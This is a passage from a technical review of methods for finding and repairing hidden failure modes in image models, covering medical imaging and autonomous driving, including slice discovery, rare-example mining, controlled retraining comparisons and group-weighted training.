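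Koch and colleagues therefore compare whole batches of images. One of their tests, *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures how similar images are within the old batch, within the new batch, and between the two. If images resemble their own batch more than the other one, the mix of images may have changed. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the test shuffles images between the batches many times and counts how often a gap at least that large appears. They report that a version with a learned measure of similarity reliably detected changes in the mix, in images of digits and of lymph-node tissue. For the tissue images, they had increased the share from a hospital where the tumour classifier did worse. Such an alarm gives staff a reason to recheck the model's accuracy, but it does not identify which patients are at risk.

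### Disagreement and human overrides

Developers can also run several models and flag the cases on which they disagree. This fails when the models make the same mistake, which may be common in object detection. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) ranked groups of similar road scenes by how badly each of four detectors performed on them. The detectors' worst 10% of groups overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that detection errors come mainly from the difficulty of the task and classification errors mainly from the training data. Comparing two detectors would still reveal a problem if they got the same cyclist wrong in different ways, but the result suggests that a second detector adds less protection than a second classifier.

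Human overrides can flag exceptions without a score. When a safety driver takes the wheel or a radiologist rejects the software's finding, the correction often also serves as a label. However, some overrides are false alarms, because a driver who takes over early can't know whether the car would have handled the situation safely. People who trust the software too much also fail to flag its errors. Overrides are therefore most useful for finding errors that are obvious to people.

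### Explaining a group of failures

A developer who knows only that a model failed on 200 scans can't tell what data to collect. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues described three ways to find the subgroups behind such failures and tried them on X-rays.

*Schema completion* means listing the subclasses of a condition in advance and labelling them in the test data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied it to a model that detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. (AUC, also called AUROC, is here the chance that the model ranks a random fracture above a random healthy hip.) The model found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These rates imply that it missed about 12 of 643 fractures,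 and that about seven of those were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total.

The same method gave a different result on MURA, a public set of limb X-rays that radiologists had labelled only as normal or abnormal. The model's overall AUC was 0.91. It was 0.98 for metal hardware such as screws, although hardware was the rarest of the three subclasses the researchers counted, and 0.76 for worn joints, the most common. A radiologist's later review found that the original labels had marked only 60% of worn joints as abnormal, so the model had learned from wrong labels. Collecting more X-rays labelled the same way would not have corrected these errors. Schema completion also takes a lot of expert time and finds only the subclasses that somebody thought to list.

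In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model for CXR14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no chest drain. He then labelled the drains across the test set, and the numbers confirmed the pattern:

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Correct when the model reports one |
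|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain (80%) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

The model performed worst on untreated patients, who needed it most, and its overall AUC of 0.87 did not show this. However, an auditor finds only what they recognise and can easily overlook a rare subgroup with only a few errors.

The third method, *algorithmic measurement*, uses software to find candidate groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the X-rays of each class by the model's internal features and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, 84% of the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% of the high-error cluster, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On MURA, the clusters had similar rates of hardware and worn joints, so the method would have revealed neither problem.

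A later study, *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), found no such weakness in Annalise CXR, a commercial model trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 sets of chest X-rays, the model detected simple collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.981 and tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe aside, with an AUC of 0.997. The researchers then measured its performance separately for patients without drains, without fractures, without air under the skin, and not upright during the X-ray. In every subgroup, they could rule out an AUC more than 0.05 below the overall figure. In CXR14, the AUC for patients without drains had been 0.10 below the overall figure.

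The study by Seah and colleagues has limited independence. Its corresponding author listed an address at Annalise.ai, the company that makes the software. Harrison.ai, which previously sold its radiology products under the Annalise.ai name, cites the study as evidence on its website. However, Oakden-Rayner, who had raised the original problem, was a co-author.

Seah and colleagues credit the broad labelling, arguing that a model trained to report drains as a separate finding is less likely to rely on them to detect a collapsed lung. As circumstantial evidence, they note that the largest drop occurred in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup missing from the 124 labels. But collapsed lungs are also harder to see in those patients, and the study did not isolate the effect of the labels by testing a comparison model with fewer of them. The test data came from the same population as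 the training data and included only 65 simple collapses without a drain. The study shows that a chest X-ray model can avoid the drain problem, at least on familiar data, but it gives weaker evidence that broad labelling is the reason.

### How slice discovery works

Automatic *slice discovery* extends the clustering approach. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for a set of cases that have high errors and also resemble one another. They use validation data, which the model has not trained on, because a large network makes few errors on its own training set. Their algorithm has four steps:

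1. It records the model's loss *l<sub>i</sub>* on each image *i*, meaning how wrong the answer was. A separate pretrained network turns the image into features.
2. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbours by those features. The number *q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if image *j* is among the neighbours of image *i*, and 0 otherwise.
3. It gives each image a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

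$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

4. It outputs the images with the highest weights, and a person looks for what they have in common.

The first sum increases with errors in the chosen group, and the second increases with links within it. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The slice contains a fraction α of the *n* validation images, which is 1% or 5% in these experiments. Removing the first slice and running the algorithm again produces another.

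An invented example shows why the links matter. Suppose there are six images, a slice can hold three, each image has two neighbours, and λ is 1, so each link adds 1 to a slice's total. Three night scenes have losses of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each is linked to the other two. Two unrelated daytime failures have losses of 1.0 and 0.9, and an easy daytime image has a loss of 0.1. The three images with the highest losses are the daytime failures and one night scene. Their losses add up to 2.7, or 3.7 in total if there is one link among them. The night scenes' losses add up to 2.1, but their six links (each pair counts in both directions) bring the total to 8.1. The algorithm therefore chooses the night scenes, which an engineer can recognise as a group.

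Results on real data were similar. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, the slice for pedestrians consisted of night scenes. The detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, was 53.8% on that slice and 71.4% overall. For chest X-rays of ill patients, the sampled images from the slice were all frontal views. The model was right on 31.5% of that slice, compared with 45.5% of all ill patients. For healthy patients, the slice showed left-side views.

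To measure how often such a search succeeds, researchers use models with known weak spots. Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on 886 settings from *dcbench*, a public benchmark. Of the ten images it ranked highest, 47% to 61% belonged to the slice on which the model was known to be weak, depending on the type of flaw. Domino, an older clustering method, reached 36% to 53%. Even with the better method, half of the ten images a person reviews may be irrelevant.

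### Describing groups in words

Unlike clustering methods, HiBug2 describes images before it looks for failures. A vision-language model proposes attributes, such as visibility or background clutter, and tags every image with them. The software then looks for combinations of tags on which the tested model performs poorly. The tags describe each resulting slice, so a person doesn't have to interpret it as they would a cluster.

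Such a search tests so many combinations that some look bad by chance. HiBug2 keeps groups with as few as ten images and reports those that score at least 20 points below the model's average. If a model were right 78% of the time on every kind of image, about 5% of its ten-image groups would still fall that far below average. HiBug2 reported 4,808 groups for one object detector, and some of these may be noise.

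*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, adds a check against this. A language model writes descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently as the fit improved.

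Zhang and colleagues compared their 102 slices with 3,666 from HiBug2 on a benchmark of expert-defined failures. Of their slices, 74% matched a defined failure, and together they covered 90% of the failures, compared with 36% and 71% for HiBug2. The task was easier than real debugging because the team built the benchmark itself, a language model judged the matches, and the data contained no errors outside the defined failures. The statistical check improved the combined score by only 3.7% over a simple error threshold, so most of the advantage probably came from the fuller descriptions.

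Slices also help only if people understand them. Chen and colleagues quote automatic descriptions from older methods, such as "a photo of setup by banana". They cite a human evaluation by Johnson and colleagues (2023), *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, for the point that irrelevant or contradictory descriptions confuse people who try to act on them. Chen and colleagues were arguing for their own alternative, but it is hard to see how an engineer could use a description like the one they quote.

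### Subgroup discovery for monitoring hospital models

Hospitals usually check a model's accuracy by sex, age and other recorded details. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested whether clustering finds weaknesses that those details miss. They adapted Domino, which groups images that have similar features and similar predictions, so that it no longer needs the correct diagnosis to form the groups. (Someone still has to supply diagnoses before anyone can measure accuracy in them.)

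On chest X-rays, clustering found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups had accuracy of about 90%. Dividing patients by recorded details revealed no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, one subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of 5%. The model must have labelled at least about 680 of the benign lesions as malignant, so most of its errors were false alarms rather than missed cancers.

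Part of the gap may come from the method. The clustering uses the model's predictions, and where cancer is rare, a group of lesions that the model labels malignant will consist mostly of false alarms. Extreme results are also more likely among fifteen clusters than between two sexes. Bissoto and colleagues partly address this by adding artificial marks to X-rays, so that they knew the true subgroups. The clusters recovered the hidden differences in accuracy, including those from a mark that was missing from the recorded details. Clustering is therefore a sensible addition to the usual checks, but staff should examine a subgroup with poor results before concluding that those results have a separate cause.

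### What slices add to a repair

If a slice identifies a real weakness, adding data from it should help more than adding the same amount of randomly chosen data. Yu and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays and on photographs of faces, where the model had to recognise blond hair. For the X-rays, they added images with the views their slices had revealed. For the faces, they added images of blond men and images from a slice of non-blond women in vintage styles. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on three tasks, choosing new images from the slices where performance was worst. All figures are percentages.

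| Task and measure | Original model | With random data | With slice-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: chest X-rays, accuracy on the worst group | 40.3 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Yu and colleagues: hair colour, accuracy on the worst group | 37.8 | 42.4 | 59.8 |
| Chen and colleagues: types of bear, accuracy | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Chen and colleagues: body pose, average precision | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
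| Chen and colleagues: objects in road scenes, average precision | 65.1 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

Slice-guided data did better than random data in every row, but the margin varied. Random data produced about a third of the gain on chest X-rays and more than half of the gain on bears, so a company that compared its model only before and after a repair would wrongly credit the slices with all of it. On road scenes, 500 slice-guided images added 3.2 points, while 500 random ones added almost nothing.

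Average accuracy on the chest X-rays rose only from 88.1% with random data to 88.7% with guided data, while accuracy for the worst group rose 20 points. The results don't show whether guided data helped only the cases it targeted (local repair) or other cases too (transfer). For hair colour, the worst group was probably the blond men whom Yu and colleagues had targeted, in which case that gain was a local repair. They also retrained each model only three times.

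Zhang and colleagues repaired a detector without new data by giving more weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people. Average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2% to 33.6%, compared with 28.6% after ordinary extra training on all the bicycle images. The two approaches differed in both training method and choice of images, and no control gave extra weight to random bicycles. Some of the gain may therefore be unrelated to the choice of partly hidden bicycles.

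### Where a model fails, and why

A slice describes where a model fails, but not why. If a detector misses pedestrians at night because the training set has few night scenes, more images would help. If people labeled the dark images badly, better labels would help. If the camera records too little light, perhaps only a different sensor would help.

Even in the chest drain example, it is uncertain why the model did better on scans with drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected this result because drains were common in the dataset, easy to see and found on well-labelled scans. The gap in AUC is consistent with the model using drains as a shortcut, but it could also arise if collapsed lungs without drains are smaller and harder to spot. A direct test would be to digitally erase the drains and check whether the model's scores fall.

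When traits overlap, the wrong one can also look responsible for a model's errors. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue) raised the risk that the model missed an abnormality, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was associated with such misses. If distortion were more common among patients of one race in a test set, a search by race alone could show worse performance for that race. A hospital might then collect more scans from those patients when it needed more scans with distortion. Adjusting for overlapping traits narrows down the causes, but it can only include recorded traits.

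None of these methods can find a slice that is absent from the validation data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and HiBug2 is meant to overcome it by predicting which other slices will be difficult. It replaces one tag of a known bad slice with a similar tag, or has a language model propose difficult combinations. Performance on the predicted slices was 8% to 65% below the models' overall performance, so the predictions were often good. But Chen and colleagues still needed images of each slice to check the predictions. For a scene that no one has photographed, the first evidence may come from a car that encounters it on the road. A distance score could flag the car's image without a label, provided that the encoder's output reflects what is different about the scene.

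## Retraining experiments in driving

Object detectors that handle ordinary traffic well can miss most of the unusual obstacles on a road. In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,500 street scenes from Germany, Singapore and China, containing nearly 6,000 objects that block the car's path or are about to. Each is either an uncommon kind of object, such as a dog, a pushchair or a traffic cone, or an odd example of a common kind. They ran standard detectors on the scenes and measured *average recall*, the share of objects a detector finds, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely its box must fit the object. The best detector scored 12.8%, compared with 40.4% on images from the dataset that had supplied its training data. Under the most lenient requirement, it found 23.2% of the unusual objects.

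The detectors' low recall is due partly to poor vision and partly to the classes they were trained on. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside a list of six common ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a detector trained only on common classes cannot detect the others. On objects from the common classes, average recall was 18.5% to 34.6%, still below the 40% to 60% that the detectors reached on familiar datasets.

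The selection method also made the test harder. For most of the scenes, software grouped laser returns into objects, removed buildings and other background, and discarded every object that a strong detector recognised. People then reviewed what was left. Scenes picked because one detector failed on them tend to be hard for other detectors too, and the best detector's score fell to 10.2% on this part of the dataset. The detectors also date from 2022 or earlier. Newer *open-vocabulary* detectors can look for any object a user names instead of relying on a fixed list of classes. CODA's figures are therefore a 2022 baseline and a poor guide to the gap today.

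One new example per class did not close the gap. Li and colleagues gave two methods designed to learn from small samples one example of each of CODA's 34 classes. Average recall was 4.9% for one method and 6.7% for the other, and it was no higher when the scoring ignored whether the detector named the right class. Developers who want more examples have to search for them.

### Mining rare scenes from driving logs

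Waymo has published a dataset that shows how such a search works. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, selected 4,021 segments of 20 seconds for *end-to-end* models, which turn camera images directly into a path for the car. The selection had three steps:

1. Software labels the road users, their movements and the map in each driving log.
2. Rules search these labels for nine kinds of scene: construction zones, difficult intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris or animals, special vehicles such as ambulances, and manoeuvres on multi-lane and single-lane roads. One rule looks for cyclists who lose control near the car. A tenth category holds scenes that Google's language model Gemini found by searching for unusual objects, and an eleventh holds everything else.
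3. People review the results and discard the ordinary scenes.

In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automatic steps kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,100 across all categories combined. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would record about 650 such miles in that time, so most of these scenes are far more common than an event that happens once in 5 million miles. Gemini also rated the scenes as rarer than those in other driving datasets, but this is weak evidence because Gemini had helped select some of them.

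Waymo's rules apply to each scene on its own. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such triggers with ones that compare a scene with the developer's existing dataset. A rule for construction zones will keep collecting them long after the model has enough examples, while a trigger that checks the dataset would stop. Reis and colleagues want the car to make this comparison while driving, so that it records only what the dataset lacks.

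Language models can make the search more thorough. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) applied Waymo's categories to nuScenes, another public driving dataset. An open-vocabulary detector first lists possible hazards, including those with confidence as low as 15%. Several vision-language models then check the list against the images, and another model reconciles their reports. This method found 97% of the relevant scenes, compared with 48% for CLIP, an older model that matches images with text. The comparison does not measure whether training on these scenes improves a driving model.

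### Scoring a drive

Comparing a model's path with the one the car actually took would penalise other acceptable responses. For WOD-E2E, human raters instead grade three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. They deduct 2 points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. The scoring software then compares the model's path with each graded path at 3 and 5 seconds. If the graded path has grade *s*, the model's position earns

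$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}$$

Here *d* is the model's deviation from the graded path divided by the permitted deviation. The software computes this ratio sideways and lengthways and uses the larger one. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the permitted deviation is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At each time, the software takes the best result among the three graded paths. The final score is the average of these two results, with a minimum of 4.

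Suppose a path is graded 10, and a model's path is 1.5 metres to the side of it after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres after 5 seconds. The first ratio is 1.5, which earns 10 × 0.1<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.2. The second is 1, which earns the full 10. If the other two graded paths are far away, the score is 6.6.

A path into a wall and a harmless path that no rater graded can both receive the minimum score of 4, so the score does not show how bad the worst mistakes are. It is also calculated from a replay, so it cannot show whether the car would have recovered from a small error.

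The entries in Waymo's 2025 challenge that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. The best of them, Poutine, was trained using reinforcement learning with the challenge score as its reward. AutoVLA, a similar model rewarded for staying close to the recorded path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the reward, although the two models also had different training data. A third model of the same type, HMVLM, scored 7.74 after training only on WOD-E2E, without reinforcement learning. AutoVLA used two more datasets and scored lower, so adding data does not guarantee a better score.

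### Chosen examples against random ones

Random data alone produced part of the gain in the slice-guided experiments, so a fair test of mined cases needs a control that adds the same number of random examples. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) ran such a control at Waymo for *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*. They trained a vehicle detector on a labelled tenth of Waymo's public laser-scan data and hid the labels of the rest. They then used each selection method to choose 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of those available, and revealed each chosen vehicle's labels throughout its scene. A detector labelled the other vehicles automatically.

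The researchers separate rare objects, such as a flatbed trailer in plain view, from hard ones, such as a distant car that reflects only a few laser pulses, because they expect more examples to help only with the rare ones. They tried two ways of finding the rare objects:

- Five detectors that differ only in their random starting values score each object. If their scores vary widely, the object is either rare or hard. The method then drops objects that are 50 metres or more away or have 200 laser points or fewer, since these are probably just hard.
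- A *normalising flow*, a network that estimates probability densities, learns how common each combination of the detector's features is. An object with features *x* gets the rareness score

$$r = -\log p(x)$$

With natural logarithms, an object whose features are a hundred times less common scores about 4.6 higher.

The table compares these methods with four alternatives. One of them used the hidden labels to pick vehicles that the detector had missed, located badly or detected with low confidence.

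| How the method chose 1,268 vehicles | Large vehicles among those chosen | Average precision, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% | 87.3% |
| Largest predicted size | | 86.5% |
| Detector wrong or unsure, judged by the true labels | | 86.5% |
| Five detectors disagree | 13.7% | 86.9% |
| Five detectors disagree, hard objects removed | 24.6% | 88.6% |
| Uncommon features | 30.6% | 88.2% |

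Choosing training examples from the detector's own failures worked less well than choosing at random, even when the researchers knew exactly where it had failed. Choosing examples on which detectors disagreed also did slightly worse than random until the researchers removed the hard objects. Karamcheti and colleagues had found the same problem in visual question answering, where selection methods kept choosing examples that the models never learned. Many data engines begin by collecting failures, so they need a similar filter. But the differences in the table are only about a point and could partly be due to chance.

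The choice of additions mattered much more for large vehicles, which Jiang and colleagues defined as longer, wider or taller than 7 metres. Average precision on them was 35.5% with random additions and 48.3% with one of the two rareness methods. A version that combined both methods and used better automatic labels for the remaining vehicles reached about 57%, compared with 43.6% for automatic labels alone.

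The researchers defined this test group by vehicle size, not by the rule used to mine new training examples. But the uncommon-features method had picked about twelve times as many large vehicles as random selection did, so the model improved on one specific weakness for which it had received many new examples. It also improved on rare objects in general, although the researchers sorted those test objects by their own rareness score. Selecting vehicles by predicted size was too narrow an approach and did worse than random selection on vehicles overall.

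With twice the labelling budget, the combined version matched a detector trained on all the labels. The detector trained on all the labels reached only 60.2% on large vehicles, compared with 90.0% on regular ones. Choosing different examples from this dataset is unlikely to close the 30-point gap, because that detector had already trained on all of them. A developer would need more large vehicles than the dataset contains, or a different detector. Some of the rarest "vehicles" were labelling errors, so a person has to check the rarest examples before training.

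Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues at NVIDIA compared training on chosen and random images over three rounds in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020). They started with 100,000 random labelled road images and added 200,000 in each round from a pool of about 850,000. One version added the new images on which six detectors disagreed most. Another could also pick images already used in training, which gave them extra weight. The 33,000 test images were not selected by disagreement, so they did not favour either method. The figures are average precision, weighted across object sizes.

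| Training images | Random | New images chosen by disagreement | Chosen by disagreement, repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 67.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% |
| 500,000 | 68.5% | 70.5% | 71.9% |
| 700,000 | 69.2% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

Choosing new images gave a clear advantage in the first round, but that advantage had almost disappeared by the third, when most of the pool was already in the training set. Training on the whole pool gave 69.0%, less than training on the best 300,000 images, which fits the theory that noise from ordinary examples can drown out the signal from rare ones. The version with repeats did best with only 402,000 different images, so much of its advantage came from giving hard images more weight.

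The gain was concentrated in the weaker classes. In the last round, the version with repeats scored 65.3% on bicycles, compared with 56.5% for random choice, but on cars it scored slightly lower, 91.9% against 92.3%. The images chosen by disagreement also took more labelling work. In a single-round comparison, they contained 4.8 million labelled objects, compared with 3.7 million in the same number of random images. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having more objects to learn from.

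### When the test favours the method

Retraining can look more effective than it is if the test cases are selected by the same rule as the training cases. NVIDIA's second experiment shows how large this effect can be. Haussmann and colleagues tried to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. They used eight detectors to select 19,000 images from a pool of 2 million night images, and had human experts select another 19,000. They added each set separately to the original 850,000 training images, holding back a tenth of each set for testing, and repeated the split three times. The table shows improvement over the original model.

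| Test | With images chosen by experts | With images chosen by detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles, test images from both sets | +1.36% | +5.94% |
| Bicycles, test images from the experts' set only | +2.28% | +3.18% |
| People, test images from both sets | +0.74% | +3.28% |
| People, test images from the experts' set only | +1.28% | +1.35% |

On the mixed test, the detectors' choice appears more than four times as effective as the experts'. On the experts' images alone, it appears about 1.4 times as effective for bicycles and barely more effective for people. The mixed test favours the detectors' choice because the detectors selected some of its images. The test on the experts' images probably favours the experts, who tended to choose runs of consecutive video frames. If Haussmann and colleagues split the experts' set frame by frame, nearly identical images could have ended up in both training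 and testing.

A random sample of night driving would have made a fairer test. The original dataset contained few night images with cyclists or pedestrians. The experiment also lacked a control model trained on 19,000 random night images, so part of the improvement might come from adding any night images. An automatic data engine such as *AIDE* could routinely include this control by training a second model on the same number of random images in each cycle.

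The new models performed about as well as the old one on the original test set, which suggests that they still handled ordinary scenes as well. But engineers who relied on that test set would have concluded that neither repair had any effect.

Later experiments lack the same control. In *A Multi-modal Data Mining Algorithm for Corner Case*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mined Waymo's public data for objects on the road that a strong detector had failed to recognise, much as Li and colleagues had done for CODA. They then trained six detectors further on 2,560 of the mined images. Average precision rose by 1.1 to 1.3 points for three of the detectors and by 0.1 points or less for the other three. Of the 2,000 test images, 640 came from the same mining process and the rest were random. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to scenes with unusual lighting, but they had no comparison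 group trained further on random images, so longer training could explain some of the gains.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model further on the rare scenes in WOD-E2E, which raised its score on similar scenes from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model views from more cameras then raised the score by the same amount. They ran these experiments to check that better models get higher scores, and they report neither a comparison with randomly chosen scenes nor the effect on ordinary driving. The results are therefore weak evidence about the value of mined data, but they don't suggest that training on 2,037 scenes greatly improves a model. Some cities appear only in the test set, so separate scores for those cities could show whether the improvement carries over to new places.

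### Changing the training method

Developers can sometimes get better results from the rare cases they already have by changing how the model trains on them. Wang and colleagues added their new classes, which made up 0.4% of the labelled objects, to the training data. With ordinary training, average precision on these classes was 13.3% for one detector and 12.1% for another. Loss functions designed for rare classes raised these figures to 20.3% and 18.8% without reducing performance on the most common classes. These gains were larger than any of the six detectors' gains in overall precision from the mined images, although the two measures cover different classes.

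These weights had a different purpose from those in *Misaligned by Design*, which made chest X-ray models worse. The X-ray weights reflected how serious each kind of error was, while the weights for road objects compensated for rarity. NVIDIA's repeated images also compensated for a lack of useful examples, and they helped too.

Developers can also change which scenarios a path-planning model trains on and in what order, as *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022) does. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) changed the learning signal instead. It trained a driving model on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. A model that only imitated human drivers did well in easy scenarios, which the training data covered well. Adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards reduced failures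 in the hardest scenarios by more than 38%.

This result is sometimes relevant to arguments for collecting harder data, but the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A model trained by imitation learns what people did, and careful drivers rarely come close to crashing. A model trained with a reward for avoiding collisions learns directly which actions are bad, including ones no recorded driver took. If a planner fails because it lacks that information, more recordings of good driving may help little.

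## Retraining experiments in medical imaging

Researchers trying to fix a diagnostic model often already know what is wrong with it. Many work on the chest-drain problem, in which a model detects collapsed lungs far better when a drain is visible. They can design a fix for that specific problem, then check how the model performs on both the patients it should help and everyone else. Nearly all of these experiments use test data from the same source as the training data.

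### More detailed labels

A model trained only to report "fracture" can rely on a sign that most fractures share, such as a visible break in the bone. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses this problem in a simplified network. With broad labels, the network learns mainly the features common to a whole class, which are not enough to classify hard examples. If it must also name the subclass, it learns each subclass's features about as fast as the common ones and can classify the hard examples.

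The doctor can still receive a simple answer. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) describes a model that adds the probabilities of the subclasses, so 30% for an obvious fracture and 25% for a subtle one become 55% for a fracture.

The evidence that labelling tubes helps software detect collapsed lungs is suggestive but indirect. Annalise CXR, which reports drains as separate findings, had no drain problem, but Seah and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained on fewer labels. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, trained software to detect both collapsed lungs and tubes, and it performed about equally well with and without tubes. However, their software also outlines the lungs first and examines small patches of the image, so the tube labels may not explain the result.

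Labels can also record where the disease is. If a whole X-ray is labeled "collapsed lung", the label applies to the drain as much as to the lung. An outline of the collapsed area mostly excludes the drain, so the model can no longer treat the drain as part of the labeled disease. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested models on images where the usual link between drains and collapsed lungs did not hold. Models trained on yes-or-no labels had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC was 0.72 for models trained with boxes around the collapsed area and 0.82 for those trained with exact outlines. On photographs of skin lesions, models trained with outlines scored 0.73, while those trained on yes-or-no labels again did worse than guessing.

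More detailed labels take more of the experts' time. Saab and colleagues cite an estimate of one click for a yes-or-no label, a few for a box and about 100 for an outline. With very few labelled images, they gained 5 points by also training the model to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, or to different pixels of diseased tissue.

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested two prototypes on X-rays from a Munich hospital. The earlier prototype's training data had outlines for 47% of the collapsed lungs, and the later one's had outlines for all of them. The AUROC rose from 0.601 to 0.831 for untreated patients and from 0.767 to 0.892 for patients with tubes, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. But the later prototype also trained on images from additional clinics, including the Munich hospital,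 which supplied 3.4% of its training data. The comparison therefore can't show how much the outlines contributed to the improvement.

Training a model to ignore the background seems to be less effective than training it to outline the abnormality. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that methods that push a model to focus only on abnormal regions did no better than ordinary training. One possible reason is that a model must learn what the edge of a collapsed lung looks like to outline it, but not to ignore the background.

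### More examples of the weak group

The most direct remedy is to add training images of the group on which a model performs poorly. In the X-ray experiment by Yu and colleagues, this clearly worked better than adding random images.

The benefit of balancing groups in the training data depends on how differently the model represents them. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) fine-tuned *foundation models*, large networks already trained on a broad collection of images, using different mixes of chest X-rays. In two of these models, a balanced mix raised accuracy by about 3 points on groups defined by properties of the image, but it mattered less for demographic groups. The paper had predicted this from how far apart the groups were in the model's features. When a network represents X-rays from two groups similarly, training on one group also helps it classify the other. Otherwise, each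 group needs its own examples, and improving accuracy on one will probably not improve it on the other.

Sometimes developers have hardly any examples to add. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) had only five training scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of cancer. Developers can *oversample* such a group by showing its scans to the network more often, but repeating five scans adds no information about how the cancer looks in other women, and a large network can memorise all five.

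### Giving the weak group more weight

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here *f* is the model, *g* is a group with *n<sub>g</sub>* patients, and ℓ is the loss on patient *i*. Suppose a training set has 900 collapsed lungs with drains and 100 without, and a developer can choose between two models (the numbers are invented):

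| | Loss with drains | Loss without drains | Average over all 1,000 | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

Ordinary training leads to model A and group DRO leads to model B, which does much better on untreated patients and somewhat worse on the rest. Group DRO gives each group a weight and repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the larger loss. One common rule multiplies each weight by *e*<sup>loss</sup> and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal and the losses are model A's, the untreated group's weight rises to 67% after one update and 80% after two. With small datasets and fast updates, nearly all the weight can end up on a single hard group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* therefore adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality.

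The weights can have almost no effect on a large network. A network with enough parameters can memorise all 1,000 scans, which might bring the training loss down to 0.001 in both groups. The largest group loss then has almost no room to fall, even if the network does badly on new untreated patients. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced networks early in training, but that the effect faded as training continued if the network could separate the classes perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account. Roughly, many boundaries may separate the training data, but ordinary training methods tend towards the one with the widest margin, and the weights mostly change how fast the network reaches it.

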